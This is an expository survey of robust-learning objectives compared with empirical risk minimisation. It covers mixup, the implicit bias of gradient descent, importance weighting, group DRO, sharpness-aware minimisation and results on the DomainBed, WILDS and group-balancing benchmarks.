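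Mixup lowered the error of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 23.6% to 22.1% after 200 epochs of training, but only from 23.5% to 23.3% after 90. Blending only images with the same label did not produce these gains. Mixup helped much more when labels were wrong. With half the CIFAR-10 training labels randomised, the final test error was 44.6% with ERM and 12.7% with mixup. The ERM model had fitted nearly all the corrupted labels, while the mixup model's predictions differed from about 86% of them.

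Blending examples changes the solution only if the model or the loss is non-linear. For linear regression with an intercept, the residual of a blended example is the same blend of the two original residuals, and the ERM solution also minimises the mixup loss. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a logistic example in which the two solutions differ. The labels are positive for a quarter of the examples at x = −1 and three quarters of those at x = 1. ERM predicts 75% at x = 1, while mixup with uniform proportions predicts about 74.8%. The bias can be larger when the true relation is curved. If the label is x², blending the examples at −1 and 1 equally gives an input of 0 with the label 1, although the correct label is 0. But *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) shows that, for sufficiently flexible classifiers and under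 mild conditions on the data, mixup also minimises the empirical risk.

*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) expands the mixup loss around the original examples. To second order, the loss equals the ordinary loss plus terms that depend on the model's slope and curvature with respect to the input. One term penalises the squared slope in the directions in which the training inputs vary, most strongly where the classifier is uncertain. For generalised linear models such as logistic regression, this gives a complexity bound that depends on the number of directions in which the data vary instead of the number of input variables. If 1,000 variables vary in only 50 independent directions, the bound is about 4.5 times smaller.

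The same expansion suggests some protection against small adversarial changes. The size of attack it covers depends on how closely the model's gradient lines up with each input. In a small network trained on synthetic data, the worst alignment was 0.061. With uniform mixing proportions, that covers changes of about 2% of the length of the shortest input. Zhang, Deng and colleagues left open the question of stronger, multi-step attacks.

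Mixup has also improved accuracy on corrupted images, though methods that do not use pairs have done better. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu et al., 2019) compared several methods on CIFAR images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions that were absent from training. The table gives the average error of four networks.

| Training method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0% | 55.6% |
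| CutMix | 30.3% | 55.5% |
| Mixup | 23.5% | 52.6% |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 38.3% |

AugMix blends several altered copies of one image and penalises differences between the predictions on them. Although it uses no other image, it improved on standard training by three times as much as mixup did on CIFAR-10-C and by nearly six times as much on CIFAR-100-C. The mixup runs also used one-fifth of the weight decay used in the other runs, so mixup's smaller gain may not come entirely from blending. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) concluded that mixup did not substantially improve results on CIFAR-100-C for any of the networks it considered.

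Newer variants choose more carefully which parts of two images to combine. In *S²-FracMix* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained with CutMix classified 46.7% of CIFAR-100-C images correctly, and one trained with the paper's own method reached 53.8%. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 79.5% to 82.7%. The comparison includes only mixing methods, so it shows that the choice of method affects accuracy but not how much any of them improves on ERM.

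## Does the objective matter once a network fits every training example?

Most coupled objectives change the weight given to each training error. Large networks can often fit their training data exactly, which leaves no errors to weight. The objective can then affect the result only by changing the path that training takes, or by measuring something other than the training predictions.

### Networks that fit noise

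Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The table shows the results without data augmentation or weight decay.

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
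| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 10.48% |

With the same training settings, all three networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels, also without retuning.

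The Inception network's generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Training error was low in both runs, and the network size and training algorithm were the same, so none of these can explain good test accuracy. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that these networks also cannot be limited, in effect, to representing simple functions, because random labels would then have led to high training error.

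Explicit regularisation helps, but it leaves most of the Inception network's test accuracy unexplained. Data augmentation and weight decay together raised that accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. Many settings of the weights fit the true labels perfectly, and some of them must predict very badly on new images. Researchers therefore look for an explanation in implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one particular solution among the many that fit the data.

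### Why different objectives reach the same solution

When V is positive definite, the V-matrix loss r′Vr, which multiplies residuals in pairs, is zero only if every residual is zero. It therefore has the same perfect solutions as the squared error. For example, with a single input variable and distinct inputs, r′Vr adds up the squared running total of the residuals, and that total is zero everywhere only if every residual is zero.

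Two objectives with the same perfect solutions could still lead training to different ones. For a linear model that starts at zero, they do not. Suppose that f(x) = w·x has more weights than there are training examples, and that no training input is a weighted sum of the others. Let J be any differentiable function of the n training predictions. By the chain rule,

∇J = Σᵢ (∂J/∂fᵢ) xᵢ

The objective affects only the coefficients ∂J/∂fᵢ, so every step of gradient descent adds some weighted sum of the training inputs to w. Since w starts at zero, it always has the form

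w = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ

The prediction on example j is then Σᵢ aᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ). The vector of predictions is Ga, where G is the matrix of dot products xᵢ·xⱼ. G is invertible because no input is a weighted sum of the others, so a = G⁻¹y is the only choice that fits every label. If the predictions converge to the labels during training, a must converge to G⁻¹y, whatever J is.

This solution, w, also has the smallest norm of all those that fit the training data. Any other solution equals w + u, where u·xⱼ = 0 for every training input xⱼ. Since w is a weighted sum of those inputs, u·w = 0, and so ‖w + u‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖u‖², which is larger than ‖w‖².

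For example, take the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) with labels 1 and 0, and let V have 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. From zero, the first step moves the weights in the direction (1, 0, 1) for r′r/2 and (1, 0.5, 1.5) for r′Vr/2. With small enough steps, both runs still end at (⅔, −⅓, ⅓).

The proof also applies to other penalties that are functions of the training predictions, such as those of V-REx and practical IRM. In a linear model, these too lead to the smallest-norm solution if training reaches interpolation. Some objectives do not require interpolation. The single predicate φ = 1 only makes the residuals sum to zero, and HSIC is also zero when all the residuals are equal. Starting from other weights changes the endpoint, but in the same way for every objective. Adding new inputs, such as mirror images of the photographs, can also change the endpoint, because w can then move in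 new directions.

### From linear models to wide networks

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to explain disappointing results with methods for distribution shift. It defines generalised reweighting as any procedure that minimises a weighted average of per-example losses, with weights that may change at every step. This includes importance weighting, which multiplies each loss by a fixed number to imitate another distribution, and most forms of DRO.

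One demonstration used a linear model with 784 weights and six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same weights, whose norm was about 0.63.

For neural networks, Zhai and colleagues rely on the fact that a sufficiently wide network, under suitable starting conditions, behaves almost like a linear model throughout training, with the gradient of each prediction with respect to the starting weights in place of the input. They prove that if a reweighted network and an ERM network have the same starting weights and are trained with squared error, the difference between their final predictions shrinks to zero as the width grows. The theorem requires the weights on the examples to converge to positive values, which excludes versions of CVaR that keep giving some examples no weight. It also covers only weighted sums,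 so the extension from r′r to r′Vr relies on the linear proof above.

A small penalty on the distance from the starting weights does little to change this. If the penalised network's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most a multiple of √ε. In the six-image test, the three methods still converged to the same weights with a penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10, which was strong enough to keep the training loss above zero.

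### Classification and margins

Under cross-entropy, the loss on a correctly classified example is never exactly zero, so the weights keep growing and only their direction settles. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent converges in direction to the max-margin classifier. The boundary of that classifier lies as far as possible from the nearest training example.

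This happens because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the correct class's score pulls ahead of the others. Suppose the correct class leads by R on one example and by 2R on another. Their gradients are roughly in the ratio e^(−R) to e^(−2R), so at R = 10 the example nearer the boundary has about 22,000 times as much influence. Multiplying the other example's loss by 256 reduces this to 86 times, but at R = 20 the ratio is 1.9 million even with that weighting. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary have any real influence, whatever their weights.

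Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain this more simply in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*. Giving an example a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times, and the extra copies do not move the boundary that lies as far as possible from its nearest training point.

However, convergence to the max-margin direction is very slow. The loss falls roughly as 1/t after t steps, while the distance to that direction typically falls as 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss a thousandfold but only halves the distance. A classifier can therefore have 100% training accuracy and a tiny loss but still be far from the max-margin direction.

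Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights also lose their effect in non-linear networks. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most ratios gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

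The differently weighted networks also made similar predictions on individual images. On average, 82% of them agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. These figures are not quite comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs before comparing the weightings, and voting removes some of the random variation. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached conclusions consistent with theirs.

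A penalty on the squared length of the network's weights restored some of the effect of the importance weights, as did batch normalisation, but dropout did not. This difference fits the theory, because dropout does not penalise large weights. Byrd and Lipton saw a practical problem with the penalty, because its strength then determines how much the importance weights matter, and the right strength cannot be worked out from the importance weights.

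### Group DRO with and without regularisation

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) tests the same idea with a coupled objective. It compares ERM with group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss among labelled groups, on three tasks with a known spurious feature. In Waterbirds, photographs of birds are pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

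The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, both methods fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. Group DRO then gained 17 points on Waterbirds, less than a point on MultiNLI and nothing on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it does not help in this regime, which is too strong given the Waterbirds result. The slow convergence described above may explain that gain, since a network can fit every label before training has converged.

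Once regularisation or early stopping prevented a perfect fit, group DRO did far better. The regularisation was a weight penalty at 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping did.

The advantage over ERM is exaggerated in these rows, because regularisation made ERM worse on the rare groups in the two image tasks. When a model cannot fit every training example, ERM trades accuracy on small groups for accuracy on large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tuned each method separately and added a third method, which samples every group equally often.

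| Worst-group accuracy after tuning | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling amounts to ERM with fixed weights, so it does not couple the examples. It achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement on the two image tasks. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than plain ERM while group DRO gained 11 points, so the changing weights seem to matter there. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

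Small groups also overfit more. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, puts more weight on the small groups during training. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

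### Stopping before the solutions meet

Objectives that lead to the same final predictions can still give different predictions if training stops early. In the example with labels 1 and 0, suppose we use very small steps and stop when the number of steps times the step size equals 1. The squared error then gives predictions of 0.79 and 0.16, and the V-matrix loss gives 0.69 and 0.30. The V-matrix loss fits the average of the two labels faster and the difference between them more slowly, so its predictions on these overlapping inputs are closer together when training stops.

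Early stopping resembles a penalty on the squared length of the weights. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) reproduces this effect from measurements of training. V does change the solution of a kernel model with such a penalty, as Vapnik and Izmailov's formula showed.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) studies the same effect for classes of unequal size. It points out that the bias towards the max-margin classifier appears very late in training, so results about the limit may not apply well to a network whose training stops earlier. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) had already found that the weights affect how fast linear models converge on separable data.

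Many large models never reach interpolation. Developers usually train language models on most of their text only once or a few times, and the same words can continue in several ways, so the loss stays well above zero. The shared-solution argument does not apply to such training. It is more relevant to fine-tuning, where developers may train a large network with many passes over a small data set.

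### A loss with a heavier tail

To keep importance weights from fading, Wang and colleagues replace the exponential tail of cross-entropy with one that shrinks as a power of the score z, the amount by which the model favours the correct label:

ℓ(z) = 1/(z − β + 1)^α for z ≥ β

Below β, the loss can be any decreasing curve that joins the tail smoothly and keeps the whole function convex. With α = 1 and β = 1, the tail is 1/z and its gradient has size 1/z². If one example's score is twice another's, its gradient is a quarter as large, so giving it a weight of 4 keeps the two balanced however large the network's parameters grow.

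For linear classifiers on separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent approaches the direction θ of length 1 that minimises Σᵢ wᵢ/(yᵢxᵢ·θ)^α, where wᵢ is the weight on example i and every term yᵢxᵢ·θ is positive. Suppose there are two positive examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The max-margin classifier gives them equal scores whatever the weights. With α = 1, the ratio of the scores is instead the cube root of the ratio of the weights, so weighting the second example 8 times as heavily as the first makes its score twice as large.

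A similar cube root appears in their analysis of two classes of unequal size. If one class has ten times as many training examples, the usual importance weight for the smaller class is 10, but the weight in their theorem is about 1,000. With this weight, the test error on balanced data goes to zero in a suitable limit with many more dimensions than examples. The max-margin classifier's error stays above one eighth when the imbalance is large enough.

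They also tested networks that fitted all their training data. One test trained on 80% of a set of 5,000 cat and 500 dog images, and another used a small sample of CelebA with as few as 33 examples in a group. The new loss with importance weights beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9%. Raising the weights to a higher power improved results with the new loss further, but made little difference with cross-entropy. On the cat and dog images, another specialised loss was still about two points better after extensive tuning.

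The new loss is computed per example, so training on it with fixed example weights is a form of ERM. It can also help a coupled objective. On CelebA, combining it with DRO gave 8% better worst-group accuracy than combining DRO with the competing loss. Zhai and colleagues recommend such losses, and also suggest larger data sets, better starting weights from pretraining, and losses that enforce larger margins on small groups.

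### Choosing flat solutions

To distinguish between solutions that fit all the training data, an objective has to measure something besides the training predictions. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, measure how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Their method, SAM, minimises

J(w) = max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

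where L is the average training loss, usually with a weight penalty added. Each step computes the gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Suppose the loss at a distance d from one minimum is at most 50d², and at most 0.5d² from another. With ρ = 0.05, J is 0.125 at the first and 0.00125 at the second, although L is zero at both.

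With only basic augmentation, SAM reduced a wide ResNet's error from 3.5% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.1% to 16.3% on CIFAR-100. With stronger augmentation, the error fell from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. A SAM step needs two gradients instead of one, so Foret and colleagues also trained the networks without SAM for twice as many epochs and reported the better result. Extra computation therefore does not seem to explain the improvement. These networks are small by current standards, so the results do not show how much large models gain.

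SAM couples the training examples, because a single change ε has to be the worst one for the whole data set. Experiments suggest that SAM's benefit does not come from this coupling. Foret and colleagues divided each batch among several processors, and SAM helped more when each processor computed its own ε from its share of the examples. This version is closer to ERM, because if every example had its own ε, the objective would be a sum of terms that each involve one example and the weights, much like adversarial training. *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* (2024) notes that the reason this version works better is not fully understood.

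A small model suggests one possible reason. Suppose the two inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) both have the label 1, and each weight is the square of a trained parameter, wₖ = uₖ². The weights (1 − s, 1 − s, s) fit both examples for any s between 0 and 1, where s is the weight on the shared feature. With half the squared residual as the loss and a small ρ, the worst single ε raises the average loss by about (1 + s)ρ². This increase is smallest at s = 0, when the shared feature has no weight. If each example has its own ε, the increase is about 2ρ² for every s, so the shared feature is no longer penalised. *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* cites a related finding by Andriushchenko and Flammarion that smaller groups lead to sparser solutions in a similar kind of network.

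In an ordinary linear model, SAM does not favour any interpolating solution over another. A change ε to the weights shifts each prediction by ε·xᵢ whatever the weights are, so all these solutions are equally sharp. In non-linear models, sharpness can differ even between weight settings that make identical predictions, so low sharpness is not in itself a property of good predictions. For example, if f(x) = uvx, the settings u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 compute the same function, but for an example with x = 1 the second has about 50 times the curvature.

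### One function for each example

In *Functional Risk Minimization*, Alet, Gehring and colleagues (2024) propose choosing among networks that fit every training example by comparing functions instead of outputs. They suppose that each example comes from its own function, which fits it exactly.

The difference appears even when fitting a line through the origin. Suppose one example has input 1 and label 2, and another has input 10 and label 10. Least squares gives a slope of about 1.01, because changing the slope moves the prediction at 10 much more than the prediction at 1. If the noise is in the slope rather than the label, the examples have slopes of 2 and 1, and a natural estimate is their average, 1.5. This estimate still minimises a sum over examples, but the sum gives less weight to large inputs.

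Alet and colleagues say that their framework includes ERM for many common losses, and they report better performance in supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. They also describe the objective as finding the simplest model that fits the training data. Simplicity would give the objective a basis for choosing between interpolating solutions, but it does not require the error on one example to change the penalty for an error on another.

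### How far do the linear results carry?

The shared-solution proof depends on plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used alternative, rescales each weight's step separately, so the weights can leave the span of the inputs. With the two inputs above and both labels equal to 1, gradient descent from zero reaches (⅓, ⅓, ⅔). A method that always moves the three weights by equal amounts reaches (½, ½, ½), which also fits both labels. Soudry and colleagues emphasise that changing the optimiser changes the implicit bias. However, Byrd and Lipton found that importance weights also lost their effect under Adam.

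How a model represents its weights also matters. With wₖ = uₖ² and very small gradient steps, the changes in ln wₖ, rather than those in wₖ, are weighted sums of the inputs. All objectives that reach interpolation still share an endpoint, but a different one. If all three weights start at 0.01, the model ends near (0.095, 0.095, 0.905) and relies much more on the shared feature. With larger steps, this rule holds only approximately. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) finds that, in deeper networks of this type, the solution depends on the starting weights plus a correction that involves the step size and the full training path. Two objectives that follow different paths can therefore end at different solutions, though this gives no reason to expect the coupled one to predict better.

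Most practical networks are even further from the linear case. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) compares the solution gradient descent reaches with the smallest-norm solution for ReLU networks trained on squared error, but only when the data has enough dimensions. For classification, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* notes that nobody has proved that gradient descent finds the best possible margin, even for two-layer linear networks. Zhai and colleagues could not extend their result for wide networks to cross-entropy without a weight penalty, because the weights grow without limit and the linear approximation fails.

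That approximation also assumes that the gradients of the predictions barely change during training. These gradients do change in networks that learn new features, and different objectives may change them differently. The proof then no longer guarantees that a coupled objective and ERM agree, so experiments are needed to find out whether they do. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* offers one way to investigate this, by comparing a network's actual weight updates with the gradients of its loss to estimate the penalty that training implicitly applies. The method recovers known penalties and works on networks too complicated to analyse by hand.

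## Do coupled objectives beat ERM under distribution shift?

Theory does not settle whether a coupled objective and ERM lead to different predictions in practical networks, so researchers compare them by experiment. They usually train each method on several environments, such as photographs from different cameras, and test it on a held-out environment. Other experiments use the same groups for training and testing, and measure accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In both designs, researchers also have to choose the step size, the weight decay, the strength of any penalty and when to stop training, and these choices can affect the result more than the objective does.

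### Why tuning decides the comparison

Suppose twenty training runs do equally well in the training environments, but their accuracy in the test environment varies around a mean of 70% with a standard deviation of two points. If the variation is roughly normal, the best of the twenty reaches about 73.7% on average, compared with 70% for a run picked at random. Tuning on data from the test environment can therefore add nearly four points without any improvement in the method. The gain is larger for a method whose penalty can change its behaviour drastically, because that method's runs vary more.

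*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) argues that a method for distribution shift is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The paper compares three such rules. Training-environment validation holds back a fifth of the data from each training environment and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on it. This makes sense if the new environment resembles the training environments. Leave-one-out validation holds out each training environment in turn, trains on the others and tests on the one held out, then retrains on all of them with the best settings. It assumes that new environments differ from the training environments about as the training environments differ from one another. The oracle rule chooses settings using data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to rank methods, and they applied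 it only to the final network trained with each combination of settings.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets. Two use MNIST digits, one with coloured digits and the other with rotated ones. VLCS, PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet show the same kinds of object in different collections or styles, and Terra Incognita has photos of animals taken by automatic cameras in different places. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared fourteen methods, trying twenty random combinations of settings for each method and test environment. They repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 58,000 networks. For all the datasets except the digits, they started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and used the same data augmentation for every method.

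The table gives average accuracy over the seven data sets for ERM and five alternatives. CORAL adds a penalty for differences between environments in the means and covariances of last-layer representations, so it couples the examples. The version of mixup used here blends examples from different environments but does not couple them.

| Method | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-out validation | Oracle |
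|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Mixup | 66.7% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point. CORAL was an exception in their results, at 1.8 points ahead under leave-one-out validation, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. The selection rule and the network had larger effects. Changing the selection rule moved ERM's average by up to 5.5 points. On the five data sets without digits, replacing a ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by 5.3 points on average.

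On the coloured digits, the comparison depended heavily on the model-selection rule. ERM and IRM nearly tied under training-environment validation, but under the oracle rule IRM reached 67.7% and V-REx 67.0%, compared with 57.8% for ERM. So these penalties can work, but validation on the training environments did not find the settings that made them work.

A tie with ERM also gives limited information about a method because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out, most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty strength of zero. A search that finds no benefit from the penalty may choose a weak one. The averages also hide differences between data sets. IRM, V-REx and group DRO each lost about seven points to ERM on DomainNet under training-environment validation. On the other six data sets, IRM and V-REx averaged within 0.3 points of ERM, and group DRO averaged 0.8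 points below it.

CORAL's most convincing gain was on Office-Home, where it led ERM by 2.0 to 2.8 points under all three rules, with standard errors of at most half a point. This is probably a real improvement, but mixup gained 1.3 to 1.6 points on the same data without coupling the examples.

### Shifts from real use

Rotating digits or switching from photographs to cartoons is an artificial test. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten data sets in *WILDS* with shifts that occur in applications, such as a new hospital for a tumour detector or new cameras for a wildlife survey. They tuned each method on validation data that also differed in distribution from the training data. For the wildlife photographs, training, validation and testing each used different cameras, so validation measured performance in new places without using images from the test cameras.

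Low accuracy in a new environment can also mean that the task is harder there. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to detect where the plants grow close together. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second ERM model on a mixture that included examples from the test environments. They then tested both models on the same environments. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst region was 32.3% for the ordinary model and 48.6% for the one trained on the mixture, so the gap is due to the shift, not to harder images.

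The next table covers eight of the ten data sets. Figures after ± are standard deviations across training runs. The no-shift column uses the mixture comparison for cell and satellite images, and other comparisons for the rest. For comments and reviews, that column gives the average accuracy over the whole test set.

| Test | ERM, no shift | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
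| Animals, new cameras (F1 score) | 47.0 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 2.1 | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 15.1 ± 4.9 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 59.5 ± 7.7 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
| Cells, new experiments | 39.8 | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 23.0 ± 0.3 | 28.4 ± 0.3 | 8.2 ± 1.1 |
| Molecules, new structures (average precision) | 34.4 | 27.2 ± 0.3 | 22.4 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.5 | 15.6 ± 0.3 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 | 65.6 ± 1.3 | 66.3 ± 2.1 |
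| Satellite images, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 | 31.7 ± 1.2 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
| Reviews, tenth-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 52.9 ± 0.8 | 52.4 ± 0.8 |
| Code, new repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 ± 0.1 | 65.9 ± 0.1 | 65.9 ± 0.1 | 64.3 ± 0.2 |

Group DRO's 14-point gain on toxic comments is the only large win for a coupled method. It is about four times the spread between ERM runs and seven times that between group DRO runs. CORAL and IRM gained about ten points on the same data, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which sampled comments from the rare groups more often. Such sampling is a form of balancing and does not require a coupled objective.

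CORAL was also 1.8 points ahead of ERM on the animal photographs, slightly more than the spread between ERM runs. But on the molecules it was 9.3 points behind, more than fifteen times the spread between runs, so its small lead in DomainBed did not carry over. The tumour results vary too much between runs to support any ranking.

### Known groups: group DRO against balancing

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether simpler balancing does as well as group DRO, both on the toxic comments where group DRO had succeeded and on the three data sets that Sagawa and colleagues had used. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings, with five runs of each, and chose the settings and stopping point by accuracy on the worst group of a validation set.

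One baseline samples every group equally often. Another, subsampling, cuts every group to the size of the smallest before training. Both are ERM on rebalanced data. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
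| Subsampling of groups | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

Plain ERM did far better here than in the earlier comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, where it reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Much of group DRO's original advantage therefore seems to have come from a poorly tuned baseline. On toxic comments, both forms of balancing scored about two points higher than group DRO. Without MultiNLI, group DRO and equal sampling both average 81.3%, and subsampling averages 82.2%.

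Subsampling works surprisingly well given how much data it discards. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 images, so the balanced training set has 224 images instead of 4,795. Subsampling also took a median of five minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, subsampling lost 1.5 points on average, while equal sampling lost 12 and group DRO 10.3. This fits the earlier finding that the effect of weights can fade as a network fits its training data, since removing an example has a lasting effect.

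MultiNLI is the exception. Group DRO beats the best alternative there by 8.4 points, with a spread of about one point between runs. The spurious feature is a negation word, which occurs in only about 7% of the training pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic when a spurious feature affects so few examples. Subsampling keeps 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs, whereas group DRO keeps them all and gives more weight to groups with high losses. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because subsampling discards a similar share of CelebA and still does well.

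When the training data have no group labels, a method can instead concentrate on badly fitted examples. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network briefly, then trains another on data in which the examples the first network misclassified are repeated several times. JTT averaged 74.1% over the four data sets, compared with 73.5% for ERM and 76.2% for sampling the classes equally often.

All these methods used group labels for tuning, even those that did not use them in training. In these tests, group labels helped more in choosing the model than in training it. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of using group labels, group DRO's mean over the four data sets fell from 80.5% to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that ERM reached when they tuned it with group labels.

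### Retraining only the last layer

ERM can learn the right features and still have poor accuracy on rare groups. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. Suppose one feature is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. If ERM gives the bird feature a weight of 1 and the background feature a weight of 3, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Refitting these two weights on balanced data, where the background does not predict the label, would reduce the background's weight to about zero. The same image would then get a positive score, with no change to the earlier layers.

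In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) kept the features of an ERM network and refitted only its last layer on a small set with balanced groups. This matched or beat more complicated methods on benchmarks that included Waterbirds and CelebA. Refitting the last layer cannot recover information that earlier layers have discarded, such as the shape of the bird in Waterbirds. The ERM networks must therefore have represented the useful features but given them too little weight compared with the spurious ones.

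This weakens the case for coupling examples throughout training, because briefly retraining the last layer with ordinary ERM can remove much of the harm. However, this retraining needs examples from every group, and none are available in advance from a new hospital or camera. The network's features may also come largely from pretraining. Networks for these benchmarks usually start from weights pretrained on ImageNet or a large text collection, so last-layer retraining may work less well when a network learns everything from one biased data set.

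### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

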